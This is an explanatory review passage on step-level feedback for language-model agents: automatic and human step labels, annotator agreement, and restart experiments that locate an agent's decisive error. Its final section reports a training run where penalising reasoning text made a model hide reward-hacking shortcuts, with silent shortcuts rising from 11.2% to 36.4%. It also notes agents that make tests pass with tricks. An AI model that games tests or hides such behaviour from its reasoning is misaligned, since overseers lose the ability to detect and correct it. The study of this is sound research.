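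$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}(y_j = y^*)$$

If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75. This measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is right. A false statement that the model usually corrects later gets a high label, and a correct first step on a very hard problem may get 0. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people checked 450 automatic labels of this general kind and corrected 46 (about 10%).

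Uesato and colleagues observed that a model can learn to recognise bad steps from outcomes alone. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) return to this idea in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They train a judge to write out its reasoning, label each step and then predict whether the final answer is right, but reward only the prediction. If checking the steps carefully helps the judge predict the outcome, training also improves the step labels, even though nobody marks the steps. A judge with 4 billion parameters did well on a standard test of finding errors after training on only 3,200 solutions.

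Where a program can verify the result, many researchers now train language models on that check alone. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off between outcome checks and learned step rewards. Outcome checks are reliable and hard to exploit if the checker is sound, but they don't show which steps helped. Step rewards do show this, but they can be biased, and the model may learn to exploit their errors.

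### Who finds an agent's first mistake

Language models increasingly work as agents that search the web, run programs and change files, sometimes for a hundred steps or more. If only the final result is checked, that one check has to serve as feedback on every step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, describes credit assignment as the central technical problem in training them and notes that nearly all of the work tries to get feedback on each step without having people label the steps.

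People still label steps, but mainly to test automatic judges. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human labels on 1,000 runs by agents that answered questions, used software tools or handled customer requests. Two experts rated each step as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). A failed web search can be neutral, because an agent often has to explore. After a mistake, later steps that depended on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated.

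The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.77, but they had official solutions and the labels of three language models to help them. When other annotators relabelled 100 runs without the models' labels, they matched the original labels on 84% of steps. The best of 20 automatic judges matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first mistake in only 65.8% of runs. Even the strongest judges labelled too many steps as helpful and did not reliably distinguish exploration from error.

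In other studies, agreement between annotators depends heavily on the task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that three annotators looking for the decisive error agreed almost perfectly on customer-service tasks, with a kappa of 0.91. On long programming tasks, kappa was 0.67, even after the researchers removed 24 of 110 runs because no two annotators had picked the same step. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers examined teams of cooperating agents. They agreed more on which agent caused the failure (0.72 on a similar scale) than on which step caused it (0.64).

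Automatic labels show the same pattern. For *ReCast* (2026), three language models voted on which step caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed in about half the cases and split two to one in another quarter, and people reviewed the rest. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports 84% agreement between its research team and a language model when judging the steps of a system that searches documents to answer questions. Agreement was high for steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82), moderate for searches (0.52) and little better than chance for pure reasoning steps (0.12), where a judge had to decide whether a thought added anything useful.

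Labelling every step is also a lot of work. *OSReward* (2026) labelled only whether each run by a computer-operating agent had succeeded, and this still took about 800 hours, with three annotators per run and several rounds of checking.

### Restarting the agent to test a mark

Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they are right, because they may all notice the same symptom and miss its cause. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to test marks against the agent's behaviour. They took failed attempts to fix bugs in real software, restored the computer to its exact state after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of successes estimates $V(h_t)$, the chance of success after the history $h_t$ of the first $t$ steps. The cost of step $t$ is the drop

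$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

If the agent's actions have predictable effects, this drop is the negative of the action's advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH on the assumption that a trainer's feedback equals the advantage. Shen and colleagues could measure the advantage and check whether marks matched it.

In one run, a harmless-looking file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. When restarted from just before the search, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts. When restarted from just after it, the agent succeeded in none of 32. Because nothing had visibly failed yet, someone reading the transcript is more likely to mark the later step where the agent writes down its wrong diagnosis, or where a test fails.

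Four language models marked the first mistake in 47 failed runs. The measured chance of success did not drop at 107 of the 162 steps they marked, and only seven of their marks were on the decisive step. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human software engineer did so in only one of the ten. But the chance of success did not drop at five of the engineer's marked steps, out of ten that the researchers could check.

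One engineer and ten steps are too few to establish how accurate human marks are. The measurements are also noisy, with as few as 16 restarts before and after a marked step, so a small real drop can go undetected. A step without a drop may still contain a mistake, such as one the agent usually notices and repairs. Marking such a mistake makes sense if correct reasoning matters for its own sake, as in a maths lesson, but it does little to help the agent succeed more often.

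The test also shows a problem with asking for "the first mistake", because in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success fell gradually and no single step accounted for half of the loss. The owner of the weaving car has the same problem, since the lane change at step 4 was harmless until two more followed. Even with hundreds of restarts per run, the researchers' own procedure identified the exact decisive step in only 28% of simulated repetitions.

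Acting on wrong marks can lower an agent's success rate. When a controller restarted the agent from scratch at the point where measurements indicated that this would help, the expected success rate on the affected tasks rose from 44% to 57%. Restarting wherever a language model had marked a mistake lowered the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because it interrupted runs that would have succeeded.

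### Step labels on top of outcome checks

Despite these errors, step labels can help when combined with an outcome signal. Fan and colleagues had automatic judges choose the best of eight attempts at each research question. With one strong judge, choosing by predicted success alone gave 56.6% correct answers, and using step labels to choose among the attempts predicted to succeed raised this to 64.2%. The combination beat predicted success alone with all five judges they tried. The percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so the 7.6-point gain would be only four more correct answers.

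*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses step labels in training. A language model judges each action after seeing what happened next, and the agent's reward for that step is the average of $m$ such judgements plus the outcome $o$ of the whole run:

$$r_t = o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_{t,i}$$

Its experiments indicate that the additional signal helps in long tasks. It also cites RLAnything, an earlier system in which combining the two signals beat training on outcomes alone for agents that used graphical interfaces, played text games or wrote code. In both systems a model produced the step labels, so the results support giving feedback on steps but don't show that human marks would be worth their cost.

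How the labels enter the reward matters as much as their accuracy. In *AgentProcessBench*, the weakest agent had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes. Imagine three runs, with +1 for each good step and −1 for each bad one:

| Run | Share of good steps | Sum of labels |
|---|---|---|
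| Succeeds after 8 good steps and 2 bad ones | 80% | 6 |
| Gives up after 2 good steps | 100% | 2 |
| Makes 12 sensible searches and never answers | 100% | 12 |

Rewarding the agent for its share of good steps encourages it to quit, while rewarding it for the sum of its step labels encourages it to search forever. Even when every label in the table is correct, the successful run doesn't rank first. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, in general, step rewards are safe only if every action that maximises their total over the rest of the run also gives the best chance of a good outcome. Potential-based shaping meets this condition when an outcome reward is available, but a plain sum of step labels may not.

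Pairwise comparison has also returned, now applied to single steps. Two complete runs by an agent soon diverge, but two possible next steps from the same point differ only in that step. For *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a language model finds the first wrong action in a run and writes a corrected one, so the marked error and its correction form a pair with the same history. *PRO-Step* also trains on pairs of chosen and rejected steps. These pairs are as easy to compare as two answers to one prompt, and they show where the fault is, as a mark does. However, they are less useful if the wrong step was chosen. If the agent went wrong with the file search at step 6, a better version of step 20 won't teach it to search elsewhere.

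### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text often gives the clearest sign of a fault. For example, an agent may write that it can't fix a bug and will make the test pass with a trick instead. An annotator may be tempted to mark that passage as bad.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google did something similar by accident when, in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During it, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more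 common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts had also risen by 26%, from 100 to 126, the silent ones would have increased from 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a great improvement, although the model's behaviour had become worse.

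The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Only the first would also lose it the reward that shortcuts bring. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, probably made the model stop mentioning them. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

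The same could happen with human marks. Suppose the weaving car keeps a log, and at step 7 it records that it is changing lane again to get ahead. If the owner marks the log entry, the car can avoid the penalty by logging less, which wouldn't work if the owner marked steps 3 to 7 of the drive itself. Comparisons have the same risk, since a person who reads two transcripts may well prefer the one in which the agent doesn't admit to anything. A few such labels are enough, because a reward model trained on them repeats the judgement in every later episode.

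The parallel is weaker when people want the written steps themselves. A pupil reading a solution benefits whenever marking removes a false step, however the model computed the answer. Even so, the low trace error rates that Uesato and colleagues measured apply only to the visible text. Google's case is a single small run with an automatic penalty, and nobody appears to have repeated it with people doing the marking.

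Marking the action instead of the words is safer, but it doesn't fully solve the problem if annotators find faults by reading the reasoning. Suppose they catch 90% of the shortcuts that the agent mentions and 30% of those it doesn't, each shortcut earns 0.5 points, and each mark deducts 1 point. On average, the agent then loses 0.4 points for a shortcut it mentions and gains 0.2 for one it doesn't, even though every mark is on the action. A reward model that sees only the actions can reduce this difference, because it may learn from the mentioned shortcuts to recognise the unmentioned ones, but only when they can be detected from what the agent does.
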